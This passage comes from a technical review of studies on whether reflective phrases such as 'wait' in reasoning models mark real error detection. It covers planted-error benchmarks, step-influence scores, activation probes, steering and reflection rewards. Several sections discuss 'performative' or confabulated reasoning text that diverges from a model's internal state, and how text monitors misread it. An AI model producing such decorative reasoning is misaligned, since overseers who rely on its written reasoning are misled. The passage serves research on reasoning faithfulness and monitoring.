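Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that false alarms would rise while sensitivity stayed flat, as would happen if training had reinforced the word without regard to errors. The result is evidence against the view that the phrases are an empty mannerism, at least for this model, because they followed errors much more often than correct steps. But it doesn't show that the model learned a new self-monitoring skill. The same training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 52% to 85%, and a model that is better at mathematics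 should recognize more mathematical errors.

A single "wait" remains weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten is wrong and the rates from the test apply, a step followed by "wait" would be wrong about 21% of the time for the base model and 24% for the final one. The absence of the word would become more informative, since a step not followed by "wait" would be wrong about 7% of the time for the base model and 4% for the final one.

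These values don't carry over to other models. The next table counts any reflection marker, not just "wait", and compares the start and end of reinforcement learning in three OLMo models. The two Think models had supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Sensitivity, *d′* | Criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero, 7B | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
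| OLMo-3 Think, 7B | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 Think, 32B | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

After seeing the first results, Kou and colleagues predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would also write markers more readily after training, but its criterion for writing them became stricter. Anyone who wants to treat "wait" as a warning therefore has to measure its hit and false-alarm rates on the exact model version, because a monitor calibrated on one checkpoint could be inaccurate on the next.

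The test needs only sampled text and a list of markers. However, it covers only arithmetic errors, and it detects markers without checking whether the model corrects the error. According to a language model's labels, the share of markers that led to a revision within two sentences fell from 51% to 42% during the zero-RL run, but the same language model had got the revision trend wrong in the blind audit.

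### Errors in the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures whether models reach the right answer after an error, and whether it matters who seems to have made it. Each test item contains a question and a flawed answer. In one condition, the flawed answer appears in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the other, the same text begins the model's response, and the model continues from there.

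In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model corrected the 3 to 2 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its response without comment when the 3 appeared as its own answer.

Tsui calls the gap between the conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both conditions, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own text. Dividing by the accuracy in the user condition is meant to separate failing to correct an error from lacking the knowledge to do so, since a model that can fix an error in the user's text has that knowledge.

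The benchmark has three parts. The first contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. The second contains 1,313 GSM8K word problems, with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solutions. The third contains 448 harder mathematics problems, with errors that language models made themselves. Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added a word after the error in the model's own text.

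| Condition | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without it. Averaged over the three parts, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3-0324 recovered from 56.7% of the errors in its own text, or 90.2% with "Wait" added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 recovered from 90.8% without it. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off recovered from 11.7%, or 86.8% with "Wait" added, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with that mode on.

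On these problems, much of a reasoning model's advantage seems to be that it starts reconsidering on its own, which fits the amplification reading. The word it starts with varies by model, however. After a planted error, QwQ-32B most often began with "Wait,", while DeepSeek-R1-0528 most often began with "No," on the trivial questions and "But" on the other two parts. An alarm test that searched only for "wait" would underrate DeepSeek's model.

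Every item in Tsui's comparison contains an error, as in Essential AI's tests, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Tsui also didn't test a neutral opener such as "Next,", so some of the gain may come just from keeping the model writing when it would have stopped. The user condition also gives the model a new turn in which it has to write something, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this new turn from the effect of who wrote the error.

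The blind spot most likely comes from the data developers use for fine-tuning. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in the examples of several training sets. In ordinary instruction-tuning sets, the median example had none. In two sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, more than 98% of which were not about mathematics. Accuracy after an error in the model's own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on the word problems, and the blind spot shrank by an average of 76% across the three parts.

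Part of that reduction occurred because the fine-tuned model became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three parts. On the word problems, for example, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot is a ratio, so it shrinks when accuracy in the user condition falls. The increase from 1.9% to 36.3% is a more reliable sign that fine-tuning helped.

To look for the cause inside the network, Tsui recorded the activations (the numbers that the network's layers compute) at the last token of each error in both conditions and averaged the difference between them. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own text raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Moving the activations toward those the model has when reading a user's text therefore helped it correct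 its own errors, although its accuracy stayed well below the 65.2% it reached on errors in a user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that the model learned in pretraining that such words often introduce a re-evaluation.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are usually easier for a model to notice than its own mistakes. The model would seldom have written the planted value, so the value conflicts with the model's predictions at that point. The model's own mistakes fit its predictions well enough for it to write them.

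Tsui found that Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the errors planted in the word problems when they appeared in a user's message. Tsui then took 172 of the model's own uncorrected mistakes from ProcessBench, a collection of flawed mathematical solutions, and presented them in the same way. The model corrected 6.4% of them, or about 11. The ProcessBench problems are harder on average, but leaving out the two olympiad-level sources raised the figure only to 12.5%. Across three small models and two collections of natural errors, the rate ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%.

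These figures give a lower bound on how often a model misses an error that it could have corrected. The remaining errors are ambiguous, because a model that fails to correct a mistake in a user's message may not know the right method. The 64.5% blind spot therefore describes results on this test, and Tsui says it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. A hit rate on arithmetic slips may not apply to other errors either, since a model might flag three quarters of the altered sums and still miss most of its errors in choosing a method or reading the question.

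A researcher can reduce the problem by collecting a model's own failed attempts, having people or a strong model locate the first mistake in each, and cutting the trace just after it. The correct half of each pair can come from successful attempts at the same question. This takes more work, and the model may again lack the knowledge to recover, but it tests the model on the errors that matter in practice.

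### Scoring how much a step matters

A model can react to planted errors and still write many checks that don't affect its answer. To find such checks, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each sentence of a reasoning trace by how much the answer depends on it. They published the paper in October 2025 and later revised it to include newer models.

Zhao and colleagues compute their True-Thinking Score from four measurements per sentence. They cut the trace just after the sentence and append the words "The final result is", which makes the model answer at once. Then they measure the probability that it gives the same answer as it does after the full trace. They repeat this after shifting each number in the sentence by 1, 2 or 3, or after deleting the sentence if it contains no number. Finally, they shift the numbers in all the earlier sentences and take both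 measurements again.

score = ½ × (|change in probability with earlier steps intact| + |change in probability with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model calculates that 17 × 24 is 408 and then checks this by adding 10 × 24 and 7 × 24. The probabilities of answering 408 might be as follows.

| Earlier steps | Check as written | Check altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
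| Altered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score is half of 0.51, or about 0.26. Altering the check has little effect when the original working is intact, because the model can still get 408 from there. When the original working is corrupted, an intact check restores the correct answer. If altering the check had little effect in both cases, the score would be close to 0, and Zhao and colleagues would call the step decorative. The score ignores the direction of each change, so a harmful step that the model relies on also counts as one it uses.

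Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. For eight recent ones, they report the share of steps on MATH problems that scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering the step moved the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In an older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steps on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. The few influential steps were scattered through the traces but were more common near the end.

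Some of the low-scoring steps were checks, but most were intermediate calculations. The finding therefore applies to written reasoning in general, not specifically to self-verification. Calculations are probably the most common kind of step in mathematics, so their large share of the low-scoring steps may not mean they are especially likely to be decorative.

To test the score, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps, but largely held when they removed the lowest-scoring half. They also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces pruned this way. On MATH, its responses shrank from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports 66%.

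### Decorative checks

One of the decorative checks that Zhao and colleagues show comes from a problem about an octagon. The model finds that the octagon's side is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds this to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and calculates the same expression to more decimal places, which again gives 4.14. Each sentence of the check scored below 0.005. The check could have caught a rounding error but not an error in the geometry, because it reuses the same formula.

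In another example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result by repeating the algebra. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a billion, whether or not the earlier steps were altered. The result with altered earlier steps is weaker evidence against the check than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues alter only the numbers in those steps. "cot *x*" contains no numbers, so the answer probably remained in the text for the model to copy. For problems with symbolic answers, a low score may show only that the answer was already in the text.

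In a steering experiment, they tested whether changing a model's activations could make it use a correct check that it had ignored. They chose cases in which the earlier steps had been corrupted, the check was still correct and the model gave a wrong answer. They then used other problems to calculate the average difference in activations between steps with very high scores and steps with a score of 0. When they added this difference to the activations of the ignored check, the model answered correctly in about 51% of cases at the best layer they tried.

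Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with random changes for this experiment, so it is uncertain how much of the 51% depends on this particular direction. A related test also used steering to correct wrong answers, this time by making the model disregard a corrupted step. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 21% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. The learned direction did better in all nine comparisons, but sometimes by only a few percentage points.

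### Why another method finds backtracking influential

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also looked for the sentences that determine a model's answer, and reached a more favorable view of backtracking. They sampled many complete continuations from the same point in a trace and compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after a replacement that had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or changed course tended to influence the answer much more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

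The True-Thinking Score and Thought Anchors can disagree about the same sentence because the first makes the model answer at once and the second lets it continue. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 is 350" and then "Wait, that's not right." If the experimenter cuts the trace there and asks for an answer, the model has no better value to use yet, so deleting the "Wait" sentence may change little and its True-Thinking Score will be low. If the model continues, the sentence may lead it to recalculate 340 and finish with 408. Perhaps 80 of 100 continuations end correctly with the sentence, compared with 40 without it. Thought Anchors would then rank the sentence as highly influential, while the True-Thinking Score would attribute the correction to the line that states 340.

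The reverse can happen with a calculation. Changing "17 × 4 is 68" to "17 × 4 is 70" may immediately change the answer, which gives the step a high score. But if the experimenter removes the sentence and lets the model write another, the model will probably repeat the multiplication in different words, so the sentence has little influence by the Thought Anchors measure.

Neither result shows that the other is wrong. The True-Thinking Score is better for testing whether a model uses the content of a finished check, and resampling is better for testing whether an expression of doubt changes what the model does next. A claim that "wait" is decorative needs to be tested by resampling, since the word itself contains no result for the model to use. Similarly, the pruning results don't show that the removed steps were useless when the model wrote them, because a step may have led the model to a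 later line that remains after pruning.

### Redundant checks

When a trace contains several checks, altering or deleting one can also make useful checking look ineffective. Suppose a model checks its answer in three independent ways, each of which would catch a wrong answer 80% of the time. Together they catch 99.2% of wrong answers (1 − 0.2³), and any two catch 96%. If a tenth of the first answers are wrong and the model fixes every error it catches, removing one check lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, which few experiments are large enough to detect. Removing all three would lower it by almost 10 points.

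The altered-context half of the True-Thinking Score addresses this problem by corrupting the earlier working that would otherwise make the check unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out this half weakened the steering direction they derived from the scores. On MATH problems, steering then flipped 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in their two tests, down from 38.0% and 62.5%.

But this remedy puts the model in an unusual situation, where many corrupted lines disagree with one correct check and it has to answer immediately. A low score may mean that the model followed the corrupted lines because there were more of them, and it might have resolved the conflict if it had been allowed to keep reasoning.

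An experimenter can test for redundancy more directly by altering all the checks of a result together and comparing the effect with altering each one alone. If the answer changes only when all of them are altered, the checks are redundant but the model does use them. If the answer stays the same even then, the experimenter still has to plant an error in the original working and let the model continue, because a sound check of a correct answer leaves that answer unchanged.

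## Comparing the phrases with the model's internal state

A reasoning model can settle on an answer well before it writes one down. If its activations already favor one answer when it writes "wait, let me reconsider", and favor it just as strongly afterwards, the doubt probably exists only in the text. If the activations are split between two answers, the phrase may mark real uncertainty. Researchers test this by reading the activations partway through a trace, or by changing them to see whether the model reflects more or less.

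### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations without changing the model. For multiple-choice questions, researchers collect finished traces, record the activations at every token and train the probe to predict which option the model eventually chose. They then apply the probe to the opening of a new trace. If it gives option B a 95% probability after one paragraph, the activations already contain enough information to predict that the model will end with B.

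Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A probe that looked at one token at a time hardly worked. It predicted R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, when guessing would give about 28%. Their attention probe combines all the tokens so far:

probabilities of A to D = softmax(*W* × Σ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ)

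Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *a*ₜ is the weight the probe gives that token, and *W* is a table of numbers that the probe learns. Softmax converts scores to probabilities, as it does when a language model chooses its next token. This probe predicted R1's final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the traces.

Even so, a high probability doesn't show that the model has decided on an answer. The probe is trained to predict the model's eventual answers, which are usually correct if the model is strong. It may therefore detect signs of which option is correct, even if the model doesn't favor that option yet. Boppana and colleagues trained a control probe on randomly assigned answers, and its accuracy fell to 28.2%. This doesn't rule out that possibility, because no probe could learn to predict real answers from random ones. A probe also can't show that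 the model uses the information the probe detects, or why the model wrote a particular sentence.

### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace. In forced answering, they cut the trace off, made the model answer at once and read its probabilities for the four options. This uses the model's own computation, so it partly makes up for the probe's weakness. The text monitor was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read the partial trace and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer long before the monitor can.

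The test questions included 528 from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU academic test that mostly requires recall, and 157 from the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance for R1 and improved together.

They summarized the difference by comparing how quickly the monitor and the other method gained accuracy over the trace. A value near 0 means that both gained accuracy at about the same pace.

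| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figures are less reliable, because the probes were trained only on MMLU and on GPQA they predicted GPT-OSS's answers 50.7% of the time, against 67.8% for R1. The monitor's instructions also widen the gap in both models, because they told it to prefer answering "N/A" to guessing early.

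One MMLU question asks what "New World Order" meant. The probe had more than 90% confidence in R1's final answer from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asks for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe favored the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

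The Python example shows that later checking can be useful even when the model is confident early. Stopping the model at 90% would have kept the wrong answer. When Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping R1 at 95% on MMLU, it used 68% fewer tokens, and the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. Most of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but some of it mattered.

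Model size also affects the result. In the smaller models distilled from R1, probes read the final answer less accurately at the start of MMLU traces, and the gap between probe and monitor was smaller. Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall. So the same "let me think" might be performative in a large model but necessary in a small one. This comparison is rough because the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained unreliably at many layers.

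### Doubt across the response and doubt at the phrase

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash label inflection points, the steps where a model backtracked, had a sudden realization (the "aha" category) or reconsidered earlier reasoning. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

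| Inflection points per 100 steps | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

At these rates, inflection points are about twice as common when the probe isn't confident throughout. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts of belief. The overall rates, 3.8 per 100 steps for R1 and 8.9 for GPT-OSS, imply that about 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of GPT-OSS's fell in always-confident traces. The other traces contained most of the inflection points, but they also contained most of the steps.

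The other traces also don't necessarily contain a large shift, since that group includes any trace that begins at 85% and climbs steadily. Difficulty may explain part of the gap too, as it did for changes of direction in mathematics, because a harder question can both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more reflection. Sampling many traces of the same question would show whether the less confident ones still contain more inflection points.

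Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the phrases coincide with the shifts. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between two consecutive steps, and looked for inflection points in the next 10 steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. In GPT-OSS's traces, 59% of shifts had a reconsideration within the window, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS.

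In the other direction, inflection points had little or no link to the shifts that followed them in R1, and the results in GPT-OSS were mixed. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift. The link therefore holds across whole responses on MMLU but not reliably at the moment of the phrase, so a particular "wait" isn't reliable evidence that the model's internal state is changing at that point.

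The probability that the model assigns to its own words is another sign of uncertainty. *Understanding Aha Moments* averages this probability over each sentence written by models distilled from R1, and reports that sentences with reflective phrases tend to score lower than sentences that restate the problem. But a low score can also mean that the model had many equally good ways to begin the sentence, such as "so" or "next", however confident it was in the answer.

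### Comparing commitment with the written answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked commitment to an answer step by step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and most of the others were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The researchers used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. It applies the network's final word-scoring stage to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the probability of the correct answer at each step. They counted a model as committed when that probability exceeded 30%, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

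Alignment is the share of steps where the two measures agree. Suppose the probability passes 30% at the second of five steps, but the answer appears in the text only at the fifth. The measures disagree at steps two, three and four, so the alignment is 40%. Alignment averaged 61.9% over seven benchmarks and varied far more by task than by model. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged 89.7% on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro but 4.4% on a planning task.

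The measure tracks the correct answer rather than the answer the model is approaching, so a trace that never approaches the correct answer has perfect alignment. The average therefore mixes traces in which the text kept up with the internal state and traces in which the model failed.

The researchers sorted mismatches into five overlapping types, and 58.0% of the 168,302 detections were "confabulated steps". This type includes any mismatched step where the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers describe these as steps where the model has already committed to an answer and continues to write plausible reasoning, but the definition also covers steps where the text has named the answer while the probability stays low.

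They estimate that 85.4% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the model did not commit to its answer at least two steps before writing it. The 58.0% therefore doesn't measure how often models pretend to reason after settling on an answer. Their finding that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps also nearly follows from the definition.

Their experiments on the text are better evidence. When they cut traces at a purely confabulated step and had the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random steps. Replacing the text of such steps hardly affected accuracy. Much of this text seems to have little effect on the answer, like the low-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues call decorative. However, part of the 7.8-point difference may come from position if the confabulated steps tend to occur later, when more of the solution is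 already written.

Distillation from R1 changed the kind of mismatch more than the amount. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detections, while confident disagreements between the lens and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Li and colleagues did not classify steps by whether they contained reflective phrases, so these figures don't measure how often a "wait" is empty.

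### Directions that make a model reflect

Probes and lenses only read activations. To find out what causes reflection, researchers look for a direction (a pattern of change across the activations) that makes a model reflect more when they add it and less when they remove it.

Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of its responses on MATH-500, while the version distilled from R1 reflected in almost all of them. When they gave the original model the distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. They conclude that the ability to reflect was latent in the pretrained model. Imitation could also explain some of the increase, because the supplied text was in the conversational style of R1's traces and pretrained models tend to continue a text in the same style.

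They then averaged the activations at tokens just before a "wait" and subtracted the average at identical tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection followed. The result is a reflection direction, which they strengthened or weakened as the model wrote:

new activation = *h* + *α* × *v* × (*h* · *v*)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the direction, and *h* · *v* measures how strongly the direction is already present. A positive *α* strengthens the direction and a negative *α* weakens it. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

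| Model | Normal | "Wait" appended | Direction strengthened | Direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5% (1,515) | 29.6% (3,993) | 36.9% (1,836) | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) | not reported |
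| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | not reported |

In the two reasoning models, strengthening the direction made responses about 2 to 2.5 times as long and corrected only a minority of the errors. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points higher but used about 5,400 more tokens per response. Weakening the direction lowered its score by 1.5 points and reduced its token use by about a third.

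The larger gains in the other models are harder to attribute to reflection. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 9.4 points while its responses grew by only about 320 tokens, which leaves little room for extra checking. The results cover accuracy and length, but not how often the steered models reflected or corrected an answer. They also don't include a comparison with a random change of the same size.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared changing a model's activations along a chosen direction with changing them randomly, and counted the words that followed. They computed a direction for each of two models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, by running both on the same traces, which the distilled model had written. For each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence,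 roughly where the preceding sentence begins, and subtracted the overall average. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The distilled model's own direction had about the same effect. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something relevant and that fine-tuning taught the distilled model to respond to it by backtracking. This suggests how fine-tuning could create the habit. Seeing that a base model sometimes writes reflective phrases doesn't show this. The direction doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", so it probably represents a more abstract condition that precedes the word.

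Nobody has identified that condition, and it may not be the detection of an error. When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, it was active through much of an ordinary trace, sometimes with no backtracking afterward, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less so than adding the direction did.

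They measured success mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm". When they read the flagged sentences, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking, but they didn't test whether the extra backtracking corrected anything. The study covers one distilled model, so it provides no direct evidence about outcome-rewarded RL.

### A check inside a small model

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced how a model checks its own answers in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown by reinforcement learning, using R1-Zero's rewards, until its reasoning traces had a fixed form. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another and marks each as "(not 28)" or "(this works)". This consistent format let the researchers examine the activations just before each verdict.

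A probe at that point predicted the verdict with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model reaches the verdict by comparing its result with the target in the prompt, probably through its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found that 33 of the model's 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target when the model reached a correct result.

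Disabling all 33 components, or just three of them in one layer, made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 test cases. Other components, in later layers, promote words such as "success" and "incorrect". Disabling those that signal success made the model less certain, but it still wrote "this works".

This check affects what the model does next, and the model writes it without using "wait". But the mechanism only compares a result with the target and doesn't verify the arithmetic that produced it. In the printed trace, the model works out 40 − 14 − 20 as 10 − 20, or −10, when the right result is 6. It then correctly marks the attempt as "not 28" without noticing the error. Most problems also don't state the answer in the question, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the same heads would matter for those problems.

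The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a similar mechanism before reinforcement learning. With five examples in the prompt, it solved Countdown in the same format, and disabling its target-reading heads also disrupted its verdicts. The three crucial heads mattered less in the base model, which suggests that training strengthened an existing check and concentrated it in fewer components.

In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the researchers had to disable hundreds of attention heads to disrupt the check, and it often recovered anyway. In one case, disabling the heads made the model mark a correct solution as wrong, but it then corrected itself, writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." A search for reflective phrases would have found this correction but missed every check in the smaller model.

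### Real doubt without repair

These results are compatible with the finding that reflection after a first answer seldom corrects it, because a model can doubt an answer without correcting it. Suppose a model writes "wait" at 100 points where it gives its current answer a 70% chance of being right, and that this estimate is accurate. Then 70 of the answers are right, and a good check should leave them unchanged. If the model repairs 3 of the 30 wrong ones, only 3% of its reflections are corrective, even though it was uncertain each time it wrote "wait".

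An uncertain model may lack the knowledge to find the right answer, and a model that repeats a faulty method can become more confident. Some of the shifts that a probe detects occur before the model states any answer, so comparing answers misses them. The probe studies also rely on multiple-choice questions, while the correction rates come mostly from open mathematics problems.

To connect the two, a researcher can record the probe's reading and the answer before and after each reflection.

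| Probe before the phrase | What follows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the right answer | No change | A safeguard or an empty phrase; only a planted error can tell which |
| Uncertain | Confidence rises, same answer | The doubt was real, and the reflection may have resolved it |
| Uncertain | Still uncertain, or moves between wrong answers | The doubt was real, but the model repaired nothing |
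| Favors a wrong answer | Moves to the right one | A correction |

The useful measure is how much the probability of the correct option changes, because a model can also become more confident in a wrong answer. This change needs to be compared with the change at steps in other traces of the same question that started from a similar probability but contained no reflective phrase. Confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, and an unusually low probability is likely to be followed by a higher one anyway. Without the comparison, a "wait" written at the low point would appear to have caused the recovery.

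## Rewarding self-checking directly

RL that rewards only the final answer rewards checking only indirectly, so it does little to teach a model to fix the errors it suspects. Since 2025, several research groups have added rewards for self-verification. Some reward reflective words, some reward those words only when they come with measurable progress, some reward correctly judging a solution, and some reward successfully correcting one.

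### Why developers pay for checks

A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't necessarily get better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with ordinary outcome-rewarded RL, then had them judge solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After training, the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the 3-billion one and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the 7-billion one.

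In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast when models judged their own solutions. Zero-RL raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 17.5% to 41.7%, but the accuracy of its judgments fell from 50.5% to 46.6%.

Another reason to reward self-checking directly is that developers often add a length reward to save compute. This favors short correct responses and can train reflection away. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with a length reward. On the easy word problems of GSM8K, the model went from one reflective word every 105 tokens to one every 814, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

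If accuracy rises after developers add a reward for checking, the model may be catching more of its errors or making fewer in the first place. Comparing its first and final answers, as Kang and colleagues did, would distinguish the two, but most studies of these rewards don't make that comparison.

### Paying for reflective words

The reward in *REA-RL* counts four words: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". Occurrences close together count as one, so "wait, wait, wait" earns no more than a single "wait". The density *D* is the number of occurrences divided by the response's length in tokens, and the reward is

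reflection reward = min(0, *D* / *D*₀.₂ − 1)

Here *D*₀.₂ is the density that separates the lowest 20% of responses in the training data from the rest, which was one reflective word every 225 tokens. Responses above this threshold get a reward of 0, and those below it get a penalty. A response with one reflective word every 450 tokens gets −0.5, and a response with none gets −1.

GRPO adds this to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and to a length reward. In the refined version that Deng and colleagues prefer, the length reward runs from 0 for the longest response in the group to 1 for the shortest, and wrong answers get no length reward. If the shortest response is correct but has no reflective words, it totals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the longest is correct and full of reflective words, it also totals 1. A correct response of intermediate length that stays above the threshold totals 1.5, so the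 combination favors moderately short responses that keep some reflective words.

The researchers trained on about 30,000 problems with four responses to each. The table gives averages over five mathematics test sets, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Length, relative to the starting model | Tokens per reflective word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.4% | 100% | 98 |
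| Correct answer | 81.2% | 102% | 95 |
| Correct answer and original length reward | 76.9% | 57% | 255 |
| Correct answer and refined length reward | 77.4% | 51% | not reported |
| Correct answer, refined length and reflection reward | 82.1% | 72% | 110 |

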